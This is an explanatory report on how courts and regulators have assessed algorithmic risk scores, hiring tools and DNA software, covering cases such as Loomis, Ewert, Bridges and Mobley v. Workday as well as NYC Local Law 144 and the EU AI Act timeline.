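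Small changes in a question also affected whether models answered correctly. Among the 12 best models, in most sets with any failure, the model missed only one of the four questions and answered the other three correctly every time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got all 16 answers right in 67.6% of sets when it reasoned at length, but in only 35.3% when it reasoned briefly. A vendor that shortens the reasoning to save money could therefore make a screening product much less consistent without changing the model's name.

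These figures are not error rates for hiring. Almost three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images, and the better models were more consistent on text. The questions also had correct answers, while there is often no agreed best applicant. But an employer can test consistency without knowing who the best applicant is, by submitting the same applications many times in different orders and with trivial changes of format. Suppose a screening tool picks 20 of 100 applicants in each of two runs, but only 15 people are on both lists. Ten applicants were picked in one run but not the other, although nothing about them had changed.

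A bias audit could easily miss a change in which five people drop off the selection list and five others replace them. If both groups of five include the same number of women, the selection rates for men and women stay the same, so the auditor would have to compare the names on the lists.

### One person's score

Validation studies describe groups, and a person belongs to many groups at once. In the PATTERN study, 58.9% of the men at medium risk on the general scale reoffended within three years. Based on the comparison of people with equal scores, the rate is probably higher among Native American men at that level and lower among Asian men. Dividing the group further by age, type of offence and home town would eventually leave too few people to calculate a rate. Statisticians can say which of these groupings predict better on average, but the study cannot establish that any of the rates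 is a particular man's own risk.

The difficulty is easier to see at a threshold. According to GAO, PATTERN's general scale gives a man 28 points if he is 26 to 29 and 21 once he turns 30. Medium risk starts at 40 points. A man with 42 points on the day before his thirtieth birthday is rated medium risk. At his next assessment, if nothing else has changed, he has 35 points and is rated low risk, which could help him qualify for the extra credit. The points reflect a real difference between age groups, but turning 30 did not suddenly make him safer.

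A validation study cannot show that the facts in a particular file are correct. A tool may be well calibrated for 40,000 people and still give one of them the wrong score because a clerk entered someone else's conviction. The person affected needs to see the inputs to catch such an error. If any are wrong, the reviewer needs to have the score recalculated from the corrected inputs.

Later events sometimes show whether a flag was right. A benefit claimant can produce payslips, and an investigator can check them. But if a judge detains a defendant because of a risk score, the defendant can't show that he would have come back to court.

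## How courts have handled algorithmic scores

People who dispute a risk score can seldom prove that it was wrong about them, so courts have had to decide what the people who use or sell the tool must show instead. Some judges wanted evidence that someone had tested the tool on the right population, while others wanted the source code, the instructions that programmers write. Wisconsin's highest court required only a set of written warnings.

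Published rulings are a selected sample of cases. Before a court can rule, someone has to learn that a score affected them, find a lawyer, often pay an expert, and refuse to settle. A teachers' union backed the Houston case below, and civil liberties groups backed the Dutch and Welsh ones. In most bail or benefit hearings, nobody challenges the score, or the judge answers the challenge in a few spoken sentences. Published rulings therefore show how judges handle technical arguments from well-prepared parties, which probably makes courts look better at handling them than they usually are.

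### Written cautions in *State v. Loomis*

Wisconsin prosecutors said Eric Loomis drove the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores, which were high on all three scales: pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The trial judge mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation, and gave Loomis two consecutive sentences that included six years in prison.

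Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that he had a right to accurate information at sentencing and could not check the scores because Northpointe kept the weights secret. His expert, David Thompson, testified that COMPAS was not designed for decisions about imprisonment, and that the judge did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

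The Supreme Court of Wisconsin, in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), upheld the sentence without dissent. Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers listed in the report, such as how often police had arrested him, and could argue that other facts made the scores wrong. The court let judges consider COMPAS scores, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and not as the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision. It also required any report containing the scores to carry five cautions:

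- Northpointe does not disclose how COMPAS weighs the factors.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies question whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin.
- Its developer intended it for prison and probation staff, not for sentencing.

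These cautions are useful, but a judge cannot calculate anything from them. The third does not give the size of the racial difference or the scores at which it occurs, so she can't tell whether to read an 8 as a 7 or a 4.

The court did not test the research behind the cautions, and the majority wrote that it was "not in a position to evaluate" the studies before it. These were a New York study that found COMPAS satisfactory, a 2007 California review that found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending there, a 2010 California study that found it reliable, and ProPublica's analysis, published seven weeks earlier. Because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing, the court also did not consider Loomis's argument that COMPAS would fail the Daubert test.

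The majority also seems to have misunderstood some of the numbers. It reported that one COMPAS scale "achieved the value of .70, which is the conventional standard", without saying that the value was probably an AUC. A footnote gives results from .50 to .73 for predictive validity, and contrasts these with "higher scores" of .70 for internal consistency and .70 to 1.0 for re-test reliability. Internal consistency is high when answers to the questions on a scale tend to agree with one another, and re-test reliability is high when the same person gets the same score twice. Bathroom scales that always add five kilos have perfect re-test reliability, but the weight they show is wrong. Neither measure is evidence that COMPAS predicts crime. If the .50 was an AUC, COMPAS did no better than a coin toss in that study.

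The court was right that a risk score may need to take sex into account to be accurate. But the parties disagreed about how COMPAS used sex, and the court approved its use without resolving the disagreement. According to the state, officials compared each offender with a "norming" group of the same sex. If that means ranking offenders within their own sex, the riskiest tenth of women and the riskiest tenth of men both score 10. If 70% of those men reoffend but only 50% of those women do, the same score stands for different risks, as it did in Broward County. Ranking offenders this way would make the scores less accurate, whereas the court held that the use of sex "promotes accuracy".

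The trial judge had not known about the cautions when he sentenced Loomis. The court excused this because he said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". The judges had repeatedly asked both lawyers how it worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief, but the court refused it without giving a reason. Abrahamson wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get". Northpointe was not neutral and might not have revealed its weights, but it could have explained what the .70 was.

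### Who has to show that a tool works

Loomis lost partly because nobody knew how well COMPAS worked in Wisconsin, but Jeffrey Ewert won part of his case in Canada because of a similar lack of evidence. Ewert, who is Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, is serving two life sentences. He challenged five tools that the Correctional Service of Canada used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Developers had built and tested the tools mainly on non-Indigenous people. Prison officials considered the results when they set his security level, decided whether to recommend parole, and refused his requests for escorted absences.

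At trial, Stephen Hart, a psychologist called by Ewert, testified that the tools probably worked differently to some degree for Indigenous prisoners. He could not say how large the difference was or whether it was tolerable. Marnie Rice, called by the government, testified that the tools were valid and free of cultural bias. A 2013 study suggested that one of the five tools predicted reoffending among Indigenous prisoners, but Hart gave it little weight, partly because its sample was small. The judge preferred Hart's evidence. The most damaging testimony came from another government witness, a former head of research at the prison service. It showed that the service had known about the concern since 2000 and had done no research to settle it.

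The Federal Court of Appeal ruled against Ewert because he had not shown that the tools were likely to give false results. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada reversed that ruling by seven votes to two. A statute requires the prison service to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about offenders is accurate. The majority held that the service had broken this duty by ignoring a credible concern about the tools when research was feasible. The two dissenters thought the statute covered facts in a file, such as age and convictions, but not the validity of a test.

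All nine judges rejected Ewert's constitutional claims because he had no evidence that the tools overestimated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners. The lack of a validation study had helped him under the statute, which required the prison service to act, but the constitutional claims required him to prove harm. The statutory approach makes more sense because the service had the scores and could find out who reoffended, while a prisoner cannot run a validation study.

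The court did not set a standard for the tools to meet. A study reporting a good AUC for Indigenous prisoners might look like compliance, but PATTERN had good AUCs overall and still made large errors for Native American men. A court that orders validation should specify calibration and error rates for the group concerned.

The English Court of Appeal also put the duty on the public body in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). The police had mounted cameras in public places in Cardiff, and software compared passing faces with a watchlist and alerted officers to possible matches. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged the practice, and the court found it unlawful on three grounds. Officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the list and where to use the software, and the force's data protection assessment was flawed. The force had also breached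 the duty of British public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. It had never checked, or had anyone independent check, whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities, and the manufacturer would not reveal details of its training data. The lower court had seen no clear evidence of bias, but the appeal judges held that the force itself had to look for it.

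The force had figures on its alerts, broken down by sex and ethnicity. But the software had deleted the faces of everyone who did not trigger an alert, so nobody knew how many people of each group had walked past. The force could calculate the positive predictive value for each group from the alerts alone, but not the false positive rate. If there were 40 false alerts for men and 40 for women, the software might seem to treat them equally. But if 8,000 men and 2,000 women had passed the cameras, it would have wrongly flagged 0.5% of the men and 2% of the women. The appeal judges found that the force could not know whether the software was biased without these totals, but they did not find that it was biased.

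### Scores that nobody could check

*Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) concerned whether anyone could reproduce a score. The district rated teachers with software from SAS that estimated how much each teacher had raised pupils' test results relative to what the pupils' earlier results predicted. Teachers could lose their jobs over low ratings. SAS kept its programs secret, and the district did not check the calculations. The teachers' expert got limited access to the software during the lawsuit but still could not reproduce the scores.

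The federal judge in Texas held that the teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct, and let their claim of unfair procedure go to trial. He also noticed that errors were hard to fix because each teacher's score depended on the results of other teachers' pupils. Correcting one mistake meant running the whole analysis again, which could change everyone else's score, so the district might be unwilling to correct an error even if a teacher could prove it.

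The teachers also argued that the scores were too inaccurate to be a rational basis for dismissal. The judge rejected this argument, holding that this part of the constitution allows a government to use imprecise measures. The teachers could still challenge whether their scores were calculated correctly, but not whether the scores were a good measure of teaching. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers could not verify, so the software was never tested at trial.

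The District Court of The Hague went further in February 2020. The case concerned the Dutch government's System Risk Indication (SyRI), which combined records from different agencies to pick out people to investigate for benefit, tax or labour fraud. The government would not reveal the risk factors because it feared fraudsters would learn to avoid them. The groups that sued said the system could learn patterns from large amounts of data, while the government said it was a simple decision tree. The court could not determine which was right because the government had given it nothing to check. Without relying on any error rate, it ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, partly because the system was not transparent or verifiable enough. The judges also worried that using SyRI in poor neighbourhoods could reinforce prejudice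 against their residents, but they had no way to measure this.

The Wisconsin court responded to secrecy with a warning, while the courts in Houston and The Hague ruled against the authorities. Loomis at least knew the answers recorded for him, and his judge gave other reasons for the sentence. But he could not have recalculated his score from those answers, and the same problem troubled the judge in Texas.

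### DNA software and its source code

When a crime scene sample contains DNA from several people, analysts often cannot separate the profiles by eye. Software can estimate another likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the mixture would be if the suspect had contributed to it than if some unknown person had. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court considered whether the defence could see the source code of one such program, TrueAllele, before a hearing on whether the evidence was admissible. The prosecution said that published validation studies were enough, but people connected with the developer had written many of them, and the court wanted the defence to be able to check the program independently. It ordered disclosure under a protective order, which lets the defence's experts examine the code but forbids them to pass it on.

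A good statistical argument supports the decision. Researchers can test whether the software gives high ratios to people who contributed to a mixture and low ratios to people who did not. It is much harder to test whether a reported ratio of one million should have been ten thousand, because nobody knows the correct ratio. In theory, at most one non-contributor in a million should get a ratio of a million or more, so checking this limit takes many millions of comparisons. A programming error that inflates large ratios could therefore go undetected in an ordinary validation study.

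Other courts have refused access to the same program. In *Commonwealth v. Foley* (2012), a Pennsylvania court reasoned that nobody could sell the software if it were available for free (Garrett and Rudin, *The Right to a Glass Box*, 2024). That reasoning is a weak answer to a request for confidential inspection, which does not give the software away. In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court accepted that the developer's part in many of the validation studies was a legitimate concern, but thought the evidence of reliability and scientists' acceptance of the method outweighed it.

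Garrett and Rudin also describe a case in which a federal judge ordered New York City's medical examiner to disclose the code of a different DNA program. Concerns about its accuracy then came to light, and the city stopped using it. In 2019 a state judge ruled that relying on the program had been a mistake. He noted estimates that the chance of a wrong conclusion was over 50% for DNA mixtures from four or more people. Such estimates have to come from testing, so the case supports asking for performance data as well as code.

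### A refused phone contract

In Europe the right to an explanation comes mainly from data protection law. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a bad risk. When she asked for an explanation, the agency told her that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting" and gave her a score that, contrary to the assessment, indicated very good credit. In 2019 an Austrian federal court held that the agency had not explained enough, but the Vienna authority responsible for enforcing that decision refused to demand more.

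CK then went to the Administrative Court of Vienna, which had to decide exactly what the agency must hand over. It concluded that only an expert could work this out, and appointed one. The expert did not assess whether the score was accurate or whether CK was likely to pay her bill. The job was to list the minimum information that would satisfy the earlier court order, and the list contained:

- the personal data used for each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
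- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value she received for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data get the same value, for example an age band.

The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. CK could then check whether the agency had described the rule it actually used. If the described formula gave two people the same score but the records showed different ones, the description would be false.

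The Vienna court asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, whether European law required all this. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, but it did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum. It held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough on its own, because such explanations are not concise and intelligible. It suggested that the agency could explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, CK might learn that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one.

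An explanation like that is easier to use than a formula, but she would have to trust the agency that wrote it. The Vienna court worried that an explanation could be false, and the expert's list, though harder to read, was better suited to catching that.

If the agency claims that the information includes trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the court or supervisory authority, which then decides how much CK may see. A country cannot make a general rule, as Austria had, that trade secrets take priority over access. Judges and regulators will therefore have to read scoring formulas and weigh the importance of each part. The Vienna court had already found that it needed an expert for much the same task. These rules do not require the agency to show that its scores predict who pays, so CK could receive a clear and honest explanation of a score with no predictive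 value.

### The evidence in *Mobley v. Workday*

In the most closely watched American case, Derek Mobley claims that Workday's software, which employers use to manage job applications, is more likely to reject people who are African American, disabled or over 40. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally let other older applicants join his age claim. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, she saw the critical question as whether the system has a disparate impact on applicants over 40. She thought the same evidence could answer this for all of them, however much weight each employer gave to the software's recommendations.

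That evidence has been difficult to get. The plaintiff asked for data on the group membership of people in the datasets used to check the models for bias. Workday replied that "no such data exists", and Laurel Beeler, a magistrate judge in the federal trial court for northern California, accepted this in a 2025 order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The plaintiffs' own lawyers were part of the problem. In a January 2026 order in the same case, Judge Lin noted that they had not subpoenaed any employers, although they had received Workday's customer list in October, and had never filed a brief the court had requested on the bias-testing data. She wrote that the evidence suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel". Judges in an adversarial system mostly see the statistics that the parties bring, so even a statistically skilled judge would have had little evidence to assess.

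In May 2026 Beeler ruled that the plaintiffs could not have any of Workday's bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, explain that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice. Workday had said in a public fact sheet that it tests for bias, but this did not waive the privilege. Maatman and colleagues, who write for companies' lawyers, therefore advise employers to have lawyers direct their bias testing. The ruling gives employers an incentive to do so, which is bad for anyone who wants the results disclosed.

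Beeler also found that Workday did not control its customers' applicant data, although some customers had told the plaintiffs to get it from Workday. She ordered Workday to produce the workforce reports it prepares for the US government, because Workday uses its own hiring tools. But the standard report, EEO-1, counts employees by job category, race and sex. It does not cover rejected applicants or age, so nobody could use it to calculate a selection rate for people over 40.

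Workday has also argued that federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate impact claims. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts have taken this position. Judge Lin disagreed with Workday, and in July 2026 she refused to allow an immediate appeal, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

By November 2026 more than 15,000 people had joined the age claim against Workday. The company has asked the judge to break up the group, arguing that the case involves three features, which two companies built and trained on different data, and which each customer switches on and configures for itself (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that the hearing is set for 9 March 2027.

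There is a real statistical problem behind this argument. Adding up results from different employers can create a difference that exists at none of them, as in this invented example:

| | Younger applicants selected | Older applicants selected |
|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 400 of 800 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Employer B | 20 of 200 (10%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| Both together | 420 of 1,000 (42%) | 180 of 1,000 (18%) |

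Each employer selects younger and older applicants at the same rate. But more of the older people applied to employer B, which selects few applicants, so the pooled figures suggest strong discrimination. Pooling can also hide real discrimination. An analyst can avoid both errors by comparing younger and older applicants for the same kind of job at the same employer and then combining the differences. This method could in principle produce a common answer, but it requires employer data that the plaintiffs have struggled to get.

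### Source code or performance data

Lawyers who challenge a tool often ask for its source code first. The code can show whether the software does what its makers describe, and it may contain mistakes they never noticed. This matters a great deal for DNA software, because a wrong likelihood ratio may look as plausible as a correct one. The Houston teachers similarly wanted to know whether their scores had been calculated correctly.

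Code would have been less useful in most of the other disputes in these cases. Nobody can read a face recognition system's error rate from its code, because what the system learned is stored in millions of numbers that mean little by themselves. In *Bridges*, the court needed the system's results broken down by sex and ethnic group. *Ewert* was not about secrecy, and publishing every scoring rule for the prison service's five tools would not have shown whether they predicted reoffending among Indigenous prisoners.

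When the dispute is about accuracy or discrimination, a court should therefore first demand validation data and error rates by group. If the dispute is about whether the software follows its stated rules, the court should also let an expert run it on test cases, and order access to the code if the results don't settle the matter. Running the software can take little effort, as with the PSA's test scenarios. But an expert who can run only a few cases may miss an error that appears in unusual ones, so the code is sometimes still necessary.

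Some courts order disclosure only if the challenger shows a specific need for it. Garrett and Rudin criticise *Wakefield* for this. In *R. v. Gubbins*, decided in the same year as *Ewert*, the Supreme Court of Canada similarly required drivers to show why a breath analyser's maintenance records were likely to be relevant before they could get them. Cunliffe's *Charter Rights, State Expertise* considers *Gubbins* and *Ewert* together as tests of the state's claims to expert knowledge. The requirement discourages speculative requests, but it can be circular, since a defendant may need the records to find out whether the machine was faulty.

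Trade secrecy is a weaker reason to refuse disclosure than vendors suggest. A judge can protect a secret by limiting who sees it, as in *Pickett*, or by examining it privately, as in the Austrian case. A third option, from the Houston ruling, is for the company to keep its secret and the public body to stop using the scores for dismissals. Privilege is harder to deal with because it keeps the material from the other side's experts altogether. If Workday's test results had been only a trade secret, Beeler could have let the plaintiffs' statistician see them in confidence. Instead, the plaintiffs have to build their own test from employers' records.

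### The case for interpretable models

Garrett, a lawyer, and Rudin, a computer scientist, would avoid much of this argument with a right in criminal cases to "glass box" AI, meaning models that people can fully understand. A government that wanted to use a black box, a model too complex or too secret to understand, would have to justify it.

Garrett and Rudin's main claim is that interpretable models can be at least as accurate as black boxes, particularly in criminal justice, where the records contain many errors. Judges and scholars often assume instead that black boxes predict better, so that giving them up would make the public less safe. A lawyer who can see that a score depends on four prior arrests can check whether there were really four. If the lawyer can't see what the model used, a mistake in the count is likely to stay in the score.

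Justice Abrahamson's opinion in *Loomis* offers some support for this. She cited a 2014 study in which a model with only four factors (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests) predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did. If that result holds generally, Wisconsin accepted a secret formula without gaining any accuracy.

Critics reply that interpretable models have to be simpler, and that simpler models are often less accurate. Garrett and Rudin quote versions of this objection from the legal scholars Michael Rich and Tal Zarsky. It is not very convincing for tools that use a few dozen facts from a criminal record, where there may be little complexity to exploit. It is stronger for face recognition or for language models that process whole job applications, because nobody could replace those with a short checklist. A strict rule requiring interpretable models might in practice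 ban such tools from criminal cases. Garrett and Rudin could accept that, since they do not assume that the criminal system should use AI at all.

The other reply is that companies may not invest in software if they have to reveal how it works, as the court in *Foley* feared. But a foundation paid for the PSA, whose scoring is public, so such a tool can be built without secrecy. Governments can also make disclosure a condition of purchase, though some vendors may charge more or decline to bid.

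An interpretable model still needs testing. The PSA is interpretable, but it failed Joy's test in Vermont. With an interpretable version of COMPAS, Loomis could have checked how each arrest affected his score, but he would still have needed a study of how often people with that score reoffended in Wisconsin.

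## How regulators test algorithms, and with what staff

In the Workday case, Judge Lin could assess only the evidence the parties brought her, and the plaintiffs' lawyers brought very little. A regulator doesn't have to wait for a lawsuit. If the statute allows it, it can make a company hand over its data, require tests before anyone uses a tool, and repeat those tests a year later.

An agency can make little use of these powers if its staff cannot tell a good test from a bad one. US bank supervisors expect banks to test their own models, and then examine the quality of that testing. New York City requires employers to hire outside auditors. The European Union lets national authorities examine a tool's data themselves, but many member states were late to set up those authorities.

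### Bank models and "effective challenge"

Banks use statistical models to decide on loans, estimate losses and look for money laundering. From April 2011 the main US guidance on managing these models was a Federal Reserve letter, SR 11-7. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They also withdrew guidance from 1997 on examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

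The new guidance keeps the idea of "effective challenge", which means that objective experts criticise a model and get it changed if necessary. They need the expertise to understand the model, enough independence to judge it objectively, and enough standing in the bank to get changes made. A junior analyst, for example, may spot a serious mistake in a mortgage model but be unable to stop the bank from using it.

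Validation has three parts. Reviewers examine the model's design, including its data and assumptions. They compare its predictions with what happened, a step the agencies call outcomes analysis. They also keep monitoring the model as customers and markets change. If the theory behind a complicated model is too hard to evaluate, the agencies accept other checks, such as comparing its results with another model's.

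Suppose a bank's model predicts an average default risk of 3% for 10,000 new borrowers, or 300 defaults, but 390 borrowers default. If defaults were independent, the standard error would be about 17, and chance could hardly explain the 90 extra defaults. But borrowers tend to default together in a recession, so the reviewers have to work out whether the model was wrong or the year was unusual. They also face the selective labels problem, because the bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

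The agencies define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and their examples mostly concern harm to the bank. If a model wrongly refuses creditworthy people from one neighbourhood, the bank loses only the profit on those loans. A bank could therefore manage model risk well by this definition and still treat those applicants unfairly.

Two parts of the guidance would be useful to courts and welfare agencies. The bank regulators warn that even a sound model is risky when used for the wrong purpose, which was one of the objections to using COMPAS at sentencing. They also advise banks to validate the models they buy, even if the vendor keeps the code and data secret, since a bank can still compare the scores with what its customers did. Wisconsin could have done the same with COMPAS because it had the scores and the criminal records.

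The guidance is not binding. The agencies write that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", though they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets. A bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validating it if the bank takes extra care.

The guidance also does not cover fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them, such as "refuse anyone with two missed payments". A checklist like the PSA would probably count as a model, because its points come from a regression. The guidance excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies plan to ask for information about both, according to KPMG (2026). Until they issue something more specific, each bank has to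 choose its own controls for these systems.

### New York City's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, covers software that makes or strongly influences hiring and promotion decisions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool in advance.

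The auditor's main task is to calculate an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines this ratio the same way the four-fifths rule does.

In the city's worked example, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48.0%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47.0%), so the selection rate for women is 0.98 times the rate for men. It selects 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7%) and 170 of 390 black applicants (43.6%), so the rate for black applicants is 0.84 times the rate for white applicants.

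The auditor must also calculate the ratio for combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, and some of these groups are very small. The lowest ratio in the example is 0.79, for Native American women. The tool selected 7 of 17 (41.2%), compared with 52.2% of white men. The ratio is just below four-fifths, but it would have been 0.90 if the tool had selected one more woman.

An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), whose company sells these audits, argue in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* that this omits some of the people most exposed to bias, and they want the city to abolish the exception. The public would learn little from a ratio based on 17 people, and the auditor must still publish the number of applicants and the selection rate for any group left out. A regulator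 could combine those figures from several audits to get enough people for a useful comparison.

Some tools score applicants without selecting any. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. This can hide a large difference among the top scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and they are 16 men and 4 women, the selection rates are 16% and 4%, and the impact ratio for interviews is 0.25.

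### What the ratio leaves out

An impact ratio doesn't measure whether a tool chooses good employees. A tool that picked applicants at random would have ratios close to 1 in any large group. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino find the city's choice of this measure understandable, because an auditor can calculate it without knowing who would have done the job well. But an auditor needs that knowledge to check false negative rates or calibration, so the audit cannot show whether the tool rejects qualified applicants more often in one group than in another.

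The required audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability. Even perfect ratios would therefore not have rebutted Derek Mobley's claim about applicants over 40.

Auditors also have a lot of freedom over what to measure. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city does not specify whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring process. Even if a tool ranks men and women equally, managers may then interview mostly men. Pooling data from several employers can also create or conceal differences, as in the Workday dispute. An employer that already uses the tool can rely on a pooled audit only if it gave the auditor its own data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suspect that some published audits used data from outside New York, because the mix of applicants did not look like the city's.

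The city sets no minimum ratio. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that the law does not require an employer to address a disparity the audit finds. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and change nothing, although rejected applicants might use the figure in a discrimination claim.

Many employers may not need an audit. The law applies if an employer relies only on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the score and an interview equal weight seems to fall outside the law. Employers decide for themselves whether they are covered, which makes compliance hard to measure. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. An outsider cannot tell whether the other employers broke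 the law, used no such tool, or decided that their tool wasn't covered.

### One problem or seventeen

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective".

The department had reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether companies had posted the results properly, as Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144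 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Nobody had fully investigated them, and one company could have had several, so we cannot conclude that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. The sample also left out companies that ignored the law completely, because it included only those that had published audits.

The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Even if the helpline worked, applicants couldn't complain about a tool that the employer never mentioned, so a small number of complaints is poor evidence that employers comply.

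Lack of technical skill was part of the problem. The department acknowledged limited technical capability, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). It had an arrangement to get help from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, but did not consistently ask for it when deciding whether a tool was covered. It also did not use its own enforcement workbook in the reviews. Some problems on the Comptroller's list did not require a statistician to find. For example, a clerk with a checklist could have noticed a missing summary.

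The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm advises employers on these audits, report that the department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to consult the technology office and to ask for demonstrations of tools. But it refused to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. As a result, the department is unlikely to find out whether non-compliance is widespread.

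A regulator also cannot test a public body's AI tool without knowing that it exists, however good the regulator's statisticians are. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) describes a separate audit, which examined the city's reliance on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. In 2025, the Comptroller found that New York State also lacked an effective system for governing its agencies' AI.

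### Federal retreat and state rules

US federal agencies have retreated from disparate-impact enforcement since 2025, which changes the statistics they need. An agency that enforces disparate-impact law starts by comparing selection rates between groups. If an agency pursues only deliberate discrimination, a difference in those rates is at most a clue. Its investigators have more reason to examine what information a tool uses, what its designers intended, and whether an applicant's score changes when they alter only the applicant's race or sex.

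Tests that change one characteristic at a time can miss serious problems. Suppose a hiring tool marks down anyone with a two-year gap in employment and has no information about sex. Changing "Mr" to "Ms" on an application would not affect the score. But if more women than men have taken time off to raise children, the tool will reject more women. Investigators would discover this by comparing selection rates for men and women, and would then have to ask whether an employment gap predicts poor work.

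Some states still look at effects. In Illinois, using AI in employment decisions with a discriminatory effect has been a civil rights violation since January 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation. Illinois also bars employers from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires notices to applicants but not bias audits, though courts there may consider a company's bias testing when deciding discrimination claims. A judge shown one favourable test should ask how many others the company ran, because a company that tests ten versions of its data can choose the best result.

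### The EU AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The EU's AI Act has the most ambitious rules for regulators' expertise, but most of its requirements for algorithmic decision tools do not apply yet. These requirements cover "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for hiring, credit, benefits and policing. They were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them in July 2026, partly because technical standards were late and partly because member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

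| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI, with some additions from December 2026 |
| 2 August 2025 | Deadline for member states to name their authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | General start date, with exceptions |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products |
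| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk tools intended for public authorities that were already on the market |

The Act's high-risk requirements will not apply to a hiring tool that a company puts on the market before 2 December 2027, unless the company later changes the tool's design significantly. The company can keep selling the same model to new customers. This exemption gives it a reason not to change an old model, even if drift makes the model less accurate. A benefits agency with an existing tool has until August 2030 to comply.

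For most high-risk uses, a tool can go on sale without outside approval. Independent organisations called notified bodies assess some systems in advance, but the 2026 categories for their work cover only the biometric uses among the sensitive ones listed in the Act, such as remote identification and emotion recognition. The developer of a hiring or credit tool assesses its own product, and a national market surveillance authority can check it afterwards.

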